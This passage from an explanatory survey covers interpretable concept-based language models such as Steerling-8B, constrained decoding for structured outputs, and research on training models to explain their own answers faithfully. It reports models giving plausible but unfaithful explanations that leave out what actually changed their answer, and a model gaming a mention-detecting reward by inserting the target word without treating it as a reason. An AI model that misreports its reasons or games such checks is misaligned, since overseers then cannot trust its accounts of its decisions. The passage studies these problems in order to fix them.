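A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most. The ratings averaged 3.73 out of 5 after the first stage of training, which had not directly rewarded this match. This is decent evidence that many of the names fit, though the average gives little information about any one concept.

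The average concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts correctly, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in a held-out test, and at that rate a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002. The ranking score of 0.962 in Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), is more informative. Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In smaller trial runs, though, training without a residual reduced ability enough that Madsen and colleagues kept the residual.

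### Steering with a concept

If concepts drive the output, strengthening one should change what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this for 72 concepts by adding each concept's direction to the activations in earlier layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed a rhyme in a similar way. A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

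| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, first-stage model | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, first-stage model | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, second-stage model | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

At first, steering damaged the model's writing, and roughly a third of concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered. They traced both problems to a failure of validity, since the model had not been trained with this kind of steering. The exact sum in the concept layer doesn't predict the effect of steering that passes through several opaque layers first.

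The second stage therefore included short phases of steering practice. The researchers added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed it, then rewarded the model for detecting the concept and for favouring words with a high lift. In a separate trial, this practice raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark scores almost unchanged. But steering in the final second-stage model worked only about as well as a plain prompt had in the first-stage model. Some of the improvement may reflect a habit of producing associated words, which the practice rewarded.

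### What the concepts cost

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without a concept layer. The amounts of computation spanned three orders of magnitude. For each family they fitted

L*(C) = aC^α

where L* is the lowest loss that a compute budget C can reach. A more negative α means that loss falls faster as the budget grows.

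| Family | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the performance penalty as a small, fixed offset. However, the offset is in the exponent, and curves with different exponents do not stay a fixed distance apart. If these fits held at larger scales, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. The researchers suggest instead that the gap narrows because every model has the same concept library, which makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B, and so handicaps small models more. The experiments are good evidence that the penalty does not grow over the tested range. They are weaker evidence of its size at 8 billion weights, where there was no matching model without concepts.

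All four concept measures improved with more computation in both families, but forecasts based on the small models were rough. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55 for Steerling-8B. One formula had predicted 2.16, and another, which had fitted the small models better, had predicted 0.62. The overlap also rose sharply in the last third of the first training stage, so longer training did not improve every measure.

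Madsen and colleagues benchmarked Steerling-8B against open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024, that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Model | Base model, average of seven tests | After instruction training, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
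| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model is within about 10% of its peers' average, which is respectable given the difference in computation. After instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, the gap is about 26%. The peers also differ in training data and methods, so neither gap measures how much the concepts reduce performance.

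### What stays opaque

The concept layer explains only the last step of the computation. If "credit risk" adds 2.5 to the score of "refuse", the sum does not show why the earlier layers activated "credit risk". They could have responded to the applicant's debts or religion. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Guide Labs' announcement describes these as the data that "drove the output", but the technical report describes them only as similar. A passage can resemble an answer without having influenced it, and finding the influential passages would require estimating what the model would have written if it had not been trained on them. The similarity is also measured indirectly, because the search index holds embeddings (lists of numbers that represent passages) from the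 model that labelled the concepts, and a small trained network translates Steerling-8B's activations into that form.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in all these results, and its chief executive, Adebayo, co-wrote the technical report. Adebayo's 2024 essay *Interpretable Intelligence*, which he revised in March 2026, now presents Steerling-8B as a demonstration of the company's approach. A forum post about the release, titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions.

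Outsiders can test this because the weights are public. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) measured how the activation entering the output layer depends on the 33,000 named concepts, and found that about 500 of them accounted for nearly all of the dependence. That is some evidence against the objection, but they left the unnamed concepts out of the calculation, so the result does not show how much of the full prediction comes from the named ones. Five hundred concepts are also too many for a person to check, and restricting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

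### Four designs for the residual

Barbiero and colleagues also trained four small language models from scratch on simple stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, to compare ways of handling the residual. One model had a strict bottleneck with no residual, and another had an unconstrained residual. A third imitated Steerling-8B, which trains its unnamed parts not to duplicate information that the named concepts already carry. The fourth was their own design, based on the principles of isolation and consistency.

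Isolation keeps the residual from interfering with what the concepts learn. Suppose a network has to recognise apples from the concepts "round" and "small", and its residual can detect texture. If texture is the easier clue, the residual soon predicts the answer and the concept part stops learning. To prevent this, Barbiero and colleagues write the output as

f(z) = F(c) + r(z)

where z is the input, F computes a score from the concepts c, and r is the residual. They train F on its own loss, L(F(c), y), as if the residual did not exist. The residual then learns from

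L(sg[F(c)] + r(z), y)

where sg stops the training signal from reaching F. Switching off the residual therefore leaves the same concept model that training without a residual would have produced.

Consistency means that changing a concept changes the full model's score by as much as it changes the concept part's score. If making an apple less round lowers F by 0.5, it should also lower f by 0.5, so the residual cannot cancel the change.

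| Design | Prediction | Average effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| No residual | Perplexity over ten times that of an ordinary model | Strong |
| Unconstrained residual | Close to an ordinary model | About a third of the effect with no residual |
| Steerling-like | Close to an ordinary model | Weakest of the four |
| Isolated and consistent | Best of the four | About twice the effect with an unconstrained residual |

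Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so a tenfold increase means about 2.3 nats of extra loss. All four models detected concepts well, so detection accuracy was not a guide to how much the concepts affected the output. The result for the Steerling-like model is hard to compare with the others because the researchers changed its concepts by intervening on early layers. In a second test, which switched groups of concepts fully on or off, that model showed the greatest contrast in how often it favoured related words.

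When Barbiero and colleagues switched off the residual in the isolated model, its perplexity rose to about the level of the strict bottleneck. Most of the model's advantage in fluency therefore came from the residual, which has no named concepts. Isolation protects the readable part of the model but does not make the residual smaller. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models.

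The isolated design suits a user who wants corrections to have predictable effects, but it has so far been tried only at about 6 million weights, over a thousand times fewer than Steerling-8B has. Steerling-8B's losses push as much of the prediction as possible out of the residual. They are a better starting point for an auditor who wants to see everything behind an answer, although much of what they move ends up in unnamed concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another option, adversarial training that removes concept information from the unnamed pathway.

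## What does a structured output guarantee?

Far more developers ask an ordinary language model for a structured output than train a model around named concepts. A structured output is a reply in a fixed format, such as the lender's JSON with its `decision` and `reason` fields. The format can guarantee that both fields are present and contain permitted kinds of value, but not that the values are right. Enforcing the format can also change the values.

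### Training on examples and blocking tokens

Developers can train a model on many schemas (descriptions of the required fields and their types) paired with correct replies. This makes valid replies more likely but not certain. Constrained decoding instead blocks the model from choosing tokens that would break the format as it generates each reply.

In August 2024, OpenAI combined training a model to follow complicated schemas with constrained decoding. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that the trained model, a new GPT-4o, matched the schemas 93% of the time on OpenAI's own test, and 100% with constrained decoding added. An older GPT-4 model scored less than 40%.

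One of OpenAI's example schemas has a single required field, `value`, which must be a number. The permitted tokens change as the reply grows:

| Reply so far | Permitted next | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` or `{"` | Any ordinary word |
| `{"val` | `ue` | `{` |
| `{"value":` | A digit or a minus sign | A quotation mark, which would start a piece of text |
| `{"value":4` | Another digit, a decimal point or `}` | A comma, which would start a second field |

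At each step, the decoder sets the probability of every blocked token to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest:

q(t) = p(t) / (total probability of the permitted tokens)

Suppose that after `{"value":` the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to `4` and 0.2 to `5`. Masking removes the quotation mark, which raises the probability of `4` to 0.6 and of `5` to 0.4.

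To find the permitted tokens, the decoder first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid replies. A finite automaton would be enough for this schema, but it cannot match arbitrarily deep nested brackets, so OpenAI uses a more powerful kind of grammar. Preparing the grammar usually takes under ten seconds and delays only the first request with a new schema.

Even with masking, a reply can fail to match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) therefore describes the guarantee as applying to the decoding procedure, not to whether the model finishes or whether the result is correct.

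### How masking changes the choice

A mask checks only whether a valid reply is still possible, not how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose a lender's schema allows two reasons for refusing a loan, "income" and "debt". The model starts its reason with the token "in" 60% of the time and with "debt" 40% of the time. Without the mask, it would usually continue from "in" to "insufficient history", which the schema does not allow, and would finish with a permitted reason only 10% of the time, compared with 90% after "debt".

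| | "income" | "debt" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 60% | 40% |
| Probability of then finishing validly | 10% | 90% |
| Share of all unmasked replies | 6% | 36% |
| Share of valid unmasked replies | 14% | 86% |
| Share of replies with masking | 60% | 40% |

The 14% is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36). Masking leaves "income" at 60% because the mask permits both first tokens, and once it blocks "insufficient history", the output can only finish as "income". The lender would then tell many applicants that their income was too low when the model would have written something else without the mask.

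*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A grammar allows 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model assigns every five-digit string equal probability, each valid one should appear one time in 17. With masking, 00000 appears half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

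The ideal correction multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the chance that the reply will be valid if that token is chosen. Calculating that chance exactly requires considering every possible continuation. Rejection sampling, which generates replies without constraints and discards the invalid ones, produces valid replies in the right proportions but is slow when they are rare. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a 2024 alternative, ASAp, which uses earlier failures to improve its estimate of the chance that a reply will be valid.

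Özgü and colleagues instead learn the correction in advance. They let the model write 1,000 replies without a mask, record where each token falls in the grammar, and train a small predictor of whether the finished reply will be valid. In tests on database queries and logical expressions, the difference from the ideal distribution was between a fifth and a quarter of that under plain masking. The method took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) changes the model itself through reinforcement learning on replies generated under the mask, so it counts as training-time enforcement by the weight test.

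None of these corrections would give the lender an accurate reason in the example above. They would change the proportions to 14% and 86%, but over half of the unmasked replies gave "insufficient history" as the reason, and the schema would still not allow that answer. Adding it as an option would help more than improving the decoder.

### The dispute over accuracy

A required format might also make a model worse at reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute over this by testing models on the same problems with and without a required format. The figures below are percentages of correct answers when the prompt asked for JSON but the decoder didn't block any tokens. The letter task is to join the last letters of four names.

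| Model | School maths, free text | School maths, JSON | Letters, free text | Letters, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 65.4 | 77.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 56.7 | 25.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 57.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 70.1 | 28.0 |

Claude 3 Haiku's performance on maths probably fell mostly because of broken JSON, since software could not read 60% of those replies. Broken JSON cannot explain why Llama's performance fell on the letter task, where only 0.15% of replies were unreadable.

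Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, an earlier setting that made valid JSON more likely without enforcing a schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8% on the letter task in JSON mode. Every reply put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. JSON mode often improved accuracy on classification tasks. Gemini chose the right diagnosis from 49 diseases 41.6% of the time in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode, perhaps because the format restricted it to the permitted answers.

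Kurt wrote *Say What You Mean* as a reply on behalf of .txt, which makes software for structured outputs. Kurt found that one of the JSON-mode prompts for Llama included the instruction to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts that were similar for both conditions, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with a structure than without one: 78% against 77% on school maths, 77% against 73% on letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking objects as people swap them.

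The company stood to benefit from that result, but Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) reproduced most of it independently. The same approach did not fully work for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 95.1% on the object-tracking task in free text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. Poor prompts therefore explain a good deal of the original finding, but a well-prompted model can still lose accuracy when a schema is enforced.

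### Separating the prompt from the mask

Asking for JSON and blocking tokens are different changes, but the early experiments often made both at once. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated them and tested ten models with four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) on competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing.

For the six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy on the three reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, 36 already had that loss before masking. Asking for a format usually made replies shorter, and correct answers most often became wrong where length changed most. This suggests the models left out useful reasoning.

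Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format without masking, though they did badly in some cases. With masking for XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on competition maths fell by 59.4 points, compared with 2.7 points without masking. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

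Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking itself does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. They prove this for the final answer, after the model has finished a given piece of reasoning. If p is the probability of the correct answer without a mask, its probability with one is

p / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step on the way to the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the result can't be smaller than p. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer, and it counts every invalid reply as wrong.

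The loan example shows that masking can be harmless by this standard and still distort the output enough to lose much of the model's potential accuracy. If "debt" is the correct reason, the model gives it 36% of the time without a mask and 0.36 / 0.9 = 40% of the time with one. Discarding invalid replies and trying again would have given the correct reason 86% of the time, more than twice as often as masking.

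Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models. Most comparisons used no examples in the prompt. Besides enforcing JSON, they sometimes added a "validity constraint" based on a known fact about the answer. For the letter task, the answer had to have exactly four letters.

| Model and place of reasoning | No mask | JSON enforced | JSON and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, inside JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
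| Qwen3.5-9B, before JSON | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, inside JSON | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, before JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |

The four-letter rule often corrected mistakes. In one reply, the model's reasoning correctly listed o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya". The rule forced a fourth letter, and the model added the missing a.

The big gain for Qwen3.5-9B inside JSON depends partly on scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a reply as wrong if it doesn't follow the exact format, even if it contains the right answer in valid JSON wrapped in the marks used to display code. On school maths, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one, but only 0.2% of its unmasked replies passed the format check. Lee and colleagues looked for the answer even when the format was broken. Under their scoring, repairing the format does little to raise the score, which helps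 explain why they found a small loss from masking and Nguyen and colleagues found a gain.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than either effect. On the letter task with an enforced JSON format, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% in the table and 77% with Kurt's prompt, which included a worked example and a fuller description of the task.

### When a small model has no room to reason

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The main experiment tested three models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights, on five kinds of simple problem. Ray either requested JSON in the prompt or had the decoder enforce a schema that allowed only the answer.

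| | JSON requested | Answer-only schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Reply fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Reply is correct and usable by software | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Reply fits the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The two methods produced almost the same share of answers that were both correct and usable, which is the measure a software developer would care about, because many of the correct answers in the first column came in replies that software could not use. In two-step arithmetic, 32.2% of the unmasked answers were correct, but only 3.3% were both correct and usable. The models probably worked through the problems in text that the schema would have blocked.

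The effect varied by model. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with the schema because it was poor at producing JSON without one. Its accuracy also depended on the software that ran it. A larger Qwen model, with 3 billion weights, still lost 15.3 points.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. Lee and colleagues had the model answer in ordinary prose, then used a second call to the same model to rewrite that answer in the required format. Compared with a single call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in two. It uses roughly twice as many tokens.

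Thinking mode, in which a model writes private working before its visible reply, has a similar effect within one call. Formatting had lowered the six open models' scores on competition maths by 5 to 10 points. With thinking on, it lowered them by at most 3 points compared with free text that also followed thinking. Results on logic puzzles were mixed, and thinking didn't help with LaTeX writing tasks, where formatting had made the prose worse.

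Lee and colleagues found that most of the loss remained after they added worked examples or a description of the schema to the prompt. Kurt did succeed by changing the prompt, but the original prompt had left out the format altogether.

In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) have the model reason and format its answer in a single reply. The model writes freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, which starts the masking. They prefer the token that marks the end of a reply over an opening curly bracket, which is risky because it can appear during the reasoning. With this method, Llama 3 8B solved 77.9% of school maths problems.

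They compare this with 48.9% for constrained decoding throughout, but Tam and colleagues had reported that figure for a JSON request without masking. In a fairer comparison later in *Constrained Decoding*, the same model scored 77.8% with reasoning before the JSON and 71.8% with reasoning inside it. The delay is still worthwhile, and it added fewer than 15 tokens per reply. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes a related method, in which the model writes an unconstrained draft and then produces the constrained answer with the draft in context.

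If the whole response must be JSON, the schema should at least put the reasoning field before the answer. In a smaller study by Ray, adding a field for a short rationale raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, and formatting after the model had solved the problem raised it to 40.7%.

However, if a model decides on a loan in free text and a second call then formats the answer as a form, the `reason` field plays no part in the decision, even if it comes before the `decision` field. An auditor would need to keep the free text as well, because the form only summarizes it.

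### Valid and wrong

In another experiment, Ray asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar commands. All the replies fitted the schema, whether or not the decoder enforced it. Without enforcement, 91.5% of the commands were correct, but with it only 48.0% were. In 102 of the 104 failures with enforcement, the only error was the length of the meeting. One request was for 30 minutes with Leo. The resulting command, which a calendar would have accepted, had the right person, date, time and topic but a length of 180 minutes.

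This result is odd, because masking works by removing invalid replies and here there were none to remove. Something else must have differed between the two conditions. A decoder can be stricter than the check that follows it, for example by requiring a particular field order or spacing, and could then push the model away from how it would normally write the command. That would break the condition, in Nguyen and colleagues' proof, that the expected format stays the same.

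The schema required the length to be a whole number of at least 1, so 180 was valid. If a developer limited the length to 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes, the decoder would block 180 but still allow 45 for a 30-minute meeting. To catch that mistake, software would have to compare the command with the request, so Ray recommends that developers measure how often replies are valid but wrong, as well as how often they fail to parse.

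A `reason` field is harder to check than a meeting length, since there is usually no correct value to compare it with. Most schemas accept any text there, so a model that wrote "high debt relative to income" for every applicant would pass, regardless of what drove its decisions. Limiting the field to a list of approved reasons prevents nonsense, but as the loan example shows, it can also replace the reason the model would usually give with one from the list.

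## Does training a model to explain itself make its explanations true?

A schema can force a model to give a reason for refusing a loan, but it can't make that reason accurate. Developers can try to improve the reasons by training the model on self-explanations, its written accounts of why it gave an answer. What the model learns depends on the training target. Early systems learned to write what a person would have written, while newer ones are rewarded when an explanation correctly identifies what changes the model's answer.

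In nearly all of these systems, the explanation comes after the answer and so cannot affect it. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer raises separate questions.

### Learning from human explanations

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a text generator to explain why a photograph shows a particular species of bird. The generator received features of the photograph from an existing image classifier, along with the predicted species. Its loss was

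L = −log p(human sentence | image, species) − λ E[p(species | generated sentence)]

The part with the logarithm rewards the generator for predicting, word by word, a sentence that a person wrote about the photograph. The other part rewards it for generating sentences from which a separate classifier can predict the species, so details that distinguish one species from another increase the reward. The people who wrote the training sentences were only describing birds and had no classification to explain.

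The sentence-reading classifier identified the species from 59% of the new sentences, compared with 22% of those from an ordinary caption generator. But the loss does not depend on which features the image classifier used. When Hendricks and colleagues paired a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", the generator described a red belly and a blue head, colours that were not in the picture. Its description was based partly on what painted buntings usually look like. The researchers call their sentences justifications, which show how the evidence fits an answer, and distinguish them from introspective explanations of how the model reached it.

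Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to connect the text to the network's computation. Their controller predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashboard video, using attention weights that show which parts of the image it draws on. The text generator has attention weights of its own, and the loss pulls the two sets together:

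L = L_control + λ KL(α ‖ β) − log p(human explanation)

where α is the controller's attention, β is the text generator's, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

This encourages the generator to attend to the same parts of the video as the controller, but it still learns its wording from human annotators, who watched the videos and explained the driving as if they were driving instructors. The annotators were guessing at a human driver's reasons, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could supply the controller's reasons. Judges rated 66.0% of the explanations correct with the alignment term and 64.0% without it, a difference of five clips out of 250. When the generator had to use the controller's attention directly, the figure was 62.4%. The judges never saw what the controller computed, so their ratings measure plausibility. This system is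 also post hoc by the weight test, because the researchers froze the controller before they trained the generator.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained the answer and the explanation together. Their network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the first sentence has a man leaning over a pickup truck and the second has a man touching a truck, the answer is that the first implies the second. The human explanation is that leaning over the truck means touching it. The loss was

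L = αL_answer + (1 − α)L_explanation

and an α of 0.6 gave the best answers.

Training the network to explain its answers barely lowered its accuracy, which was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same design without explanations. But when Camburu and colleagues read its explanations for the 80 correct answers among the first 100 test cases, they judged only 34.68% of the explanations correct, counting partial credit. The problem did not show up in an automatic score, because the generated explanations shared about as many word sequences with human ones as human explanations shared with each other. A version that wrote the explanation first and computed its answer from that text alone got 64% of its explanations correct, but its accuracy on answers fell to 81.7%.

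### Why a correct explanation can still be unfaithful

A "correct" explanation in this experiment is a sound argument for the answer, but the network may not have used that argument to reach the answer. In this dataset, words such as "nobody" in the second sentence often accompany a contradiction. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on only the second sentence, and it still got 66 of the first 100 answers right. A network given both sentences could rely on the same cues for its answer, yet learn to use both sentences to write a good argument about how they conflict.

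Training on human explanations can't discourage a network from reacting to the word "nobody" instead of comparing the two sentences, because the target explanation is the same either way.

Prompts can have a similar effect on explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models edit an input to change their own decision. A successful edit identifies something the decision depended on, and larger models succeeded more often. A prompt that used rationales to guide the edits made them smaller and closer to the evidence people would choose, but less likely to change the model's decision.

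### Rewarding a model for mentioning what changed its answer

The model, rather than a human annotator, determines whether such an edit succeeds, so success can serve as a training target. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. The model then explains its answer to the edited question. The explanation receives a reward of 1 if it mentions a phrase that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise.

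For a loan model, the phrase might be "My manager thinks we should refuse." If adding it turns an approval into a refusal, the model gets no reward for an explanation that cites only debt. If the model would have refused anyway, it gets the reward for leaving the manager out of its explanation.

To measure the result over many questions, Cheah and colleagues use the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose 100 cases divide like this:

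| | Explanation mentions the phrase | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Phrase changed the answer** | 30 | 10 |
| **Phrase did not change the answer** | 10 | 50 |

The correlation multiplies the two kinds of agreement, subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement, and divides by the square root of the row and column totals multiplied together:

φ = (30 × 50 − 10 × 10) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) = 1400 / 2400 = 0.58

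The explanations are right in 80 of the 100 cases, but a model that never mentioned the phrase would still be right in 60. The correlation is lower, at 0.58, because it measures how well the explanations distinguish between cases, and never mentioning the phrase distinguishes none of them.

The experiments used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and two kinds of phrase. One was a random word, usually an adverb. The other was an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A.

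| Model and phrase | Familiar datasets, before → after | New datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The reward clearly worked on questions like those in training. Cheah and colleagues also say the ability generalises well to new datasets, but that is true of only one row in four.

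Training on opinions did little to improve results on random words, and vice versa. Llama gained the most, rising from 0.048 to 0.178 on random words after training on opinions. (This follows the results table; the study's text describes the same figure as transfer from random words to opinions.) Qwen gained almost nothing in either direction. A loan model trained this way might learn to report a manager's opinion but still leave out an applicant's religion.

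Training a model to detect an influence also did not reliably make it mention that influence in its explanations. In another experiment, Cheah and colleagues used ordinary supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether a phrase had changed their answer. Qwen's correlation on random words rose from 0.239 to 0.552. But when asked to explain an answer, the same models often gave a generic account, such as that the word did not affect the decision. If a model is trained only on yes-or-no questions, users may have to ask it those questions to find out whether a phrase changed its answer.

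Part of the improvement may come from changes in wording, because software detected mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word. In one published example, the inserted word was "smilingly". Before training, Qwen explained that one sentence introduced the idea of smiling without support from the other, and the software counted this as no mention. After training on opinions, the model gave nearly the same reason but used the word "smilingly", and got the reward. In another example, Llama got the reward for including "tutorially" in passing, without presenting it as a reason for anything.

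Cheah and colleagues determined only once, before training, which phrases influenced the model's decisions. They did not measure how much those decisions changed during training, and they caution that some of the gain may come from decisions moving towards the old labels rather than from better explanations.

### Explanations that follow a changing model

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on outdated labels often does not end up describing its former self. They asked models what would happen to an answer if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The models had to reply with a fixed sentence, for example that the response would change to B. The researchers determined the correct replies by running the original model with and without the hint, and did not update these replies afterwards.

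The loss was

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

where q is the question about the hint, e is the correct reply for the original model, x is an ordinary prompt and y is the answer to it. The original model's probabilities are p₀, and p stands for those of the model in training. The KL term holds behaviour steady by penalising changes in how the model answers ordinary prompts.

Even with this term, the model's behaviour drifted during training. Suppose the original model answers A when a hint suggests A, and B without the hint. The training label is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. Partway through training, the model starts answering B in both cases. A model that had only memorised the labels would still predict a change. On test questions where the old and new behaviour conflicted in this way, Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its current behaviour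 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when the model judged who was in the wrong in Reddit posts, and 63% when it decided whether to refuse requests from users in different roles. Guo and colleagues call this match between explanations and current behaviour introspective coupling.

Without the KL term, the effect reversed. The model's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

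Guo and colleagues suspect that the computation behind an explanation comes to reuse the computation behind the answer. To test this, they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint but different behaviour, copied activations from one question to the other at many layers and tokens, and measured the shift as

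shift = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

A shift of 0 means the copied activation had no effect, and 1 means the output fully matched the output for the question the activation came from. They calculated the shift separately for the model's answer and its explanation. If the answer and explanation share a computation, the copies that shift the answer should also shift the explanation.

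| Qwen3-8B | Correlation between the two shifts |
|---|---|
| Explanation training with behaviour held steady | 0.89 |
| Explanation training alone | 0.53 |
| No explanation training | 0.20 |

This is better evidence of a real connection than any score for the text because it comes from interventions inside the network, but it is incomplete. The 0.89 correlation is for the answer with the hint present, whereas the explanation has to state what the answer would be without the hint. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test for the answer without the hint, in a noisier setup, they found the correlation only when they copied from questions where the hint mattered to questions where it didn't.

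It is also unclear how closely the labels must match the model. In one experiment, the researchers regenerated the labels at every step and made a chosen share of them wrong at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right and collapsed at 60%. But coupling persisted when they replaced all of Qwen's labels with Llama's, even though the two models' labels agreed in only 53% of cases. The share of correct explanations did fall, from 88% to 69%. At very high learning rates, the model drifted far from its labels and coupling grew stronger, which the researchers' account does not predict.

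The coupling also extended to new behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions about invented sciences, without explanations. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of those questions, and for 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. If the result holds outside these narrow tests, in which each model learned about only one type of cue, a lender that keeps retraining its loan model might not need new explanation labels each time.

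The models' other abilities mostly declined only slightly, but one model, trained on refusals and general web text, lost nearly five percentage points on school maths and almost seven on a test of truthfulness. Another, trained on hints and real conversations, lost about two points at most. Because the models were also trained on this extra text, the explanation training may not have caused the losses.

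### Behaviour that nobody planted

Hints and inserted opinions are easy to study because the researcher knows which influence to look for, but real behaviour has causes that nobody chose in advance. To find such causes, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent search for odd behaviour in responses to real user prompts and investigate it by editing the prompts.

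In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code as picking a random number from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a range. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a model's behaviour, and trained two Qwen models to answer questions about themselves. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source and on planted hints that were not used in training. The improvement transferred much more widely than Cheah and colleagues found, probably because the training examples were so varied. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcript. Tools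 that describe activations, including natural-language autoencoders, did not help an outside model answer these questions.

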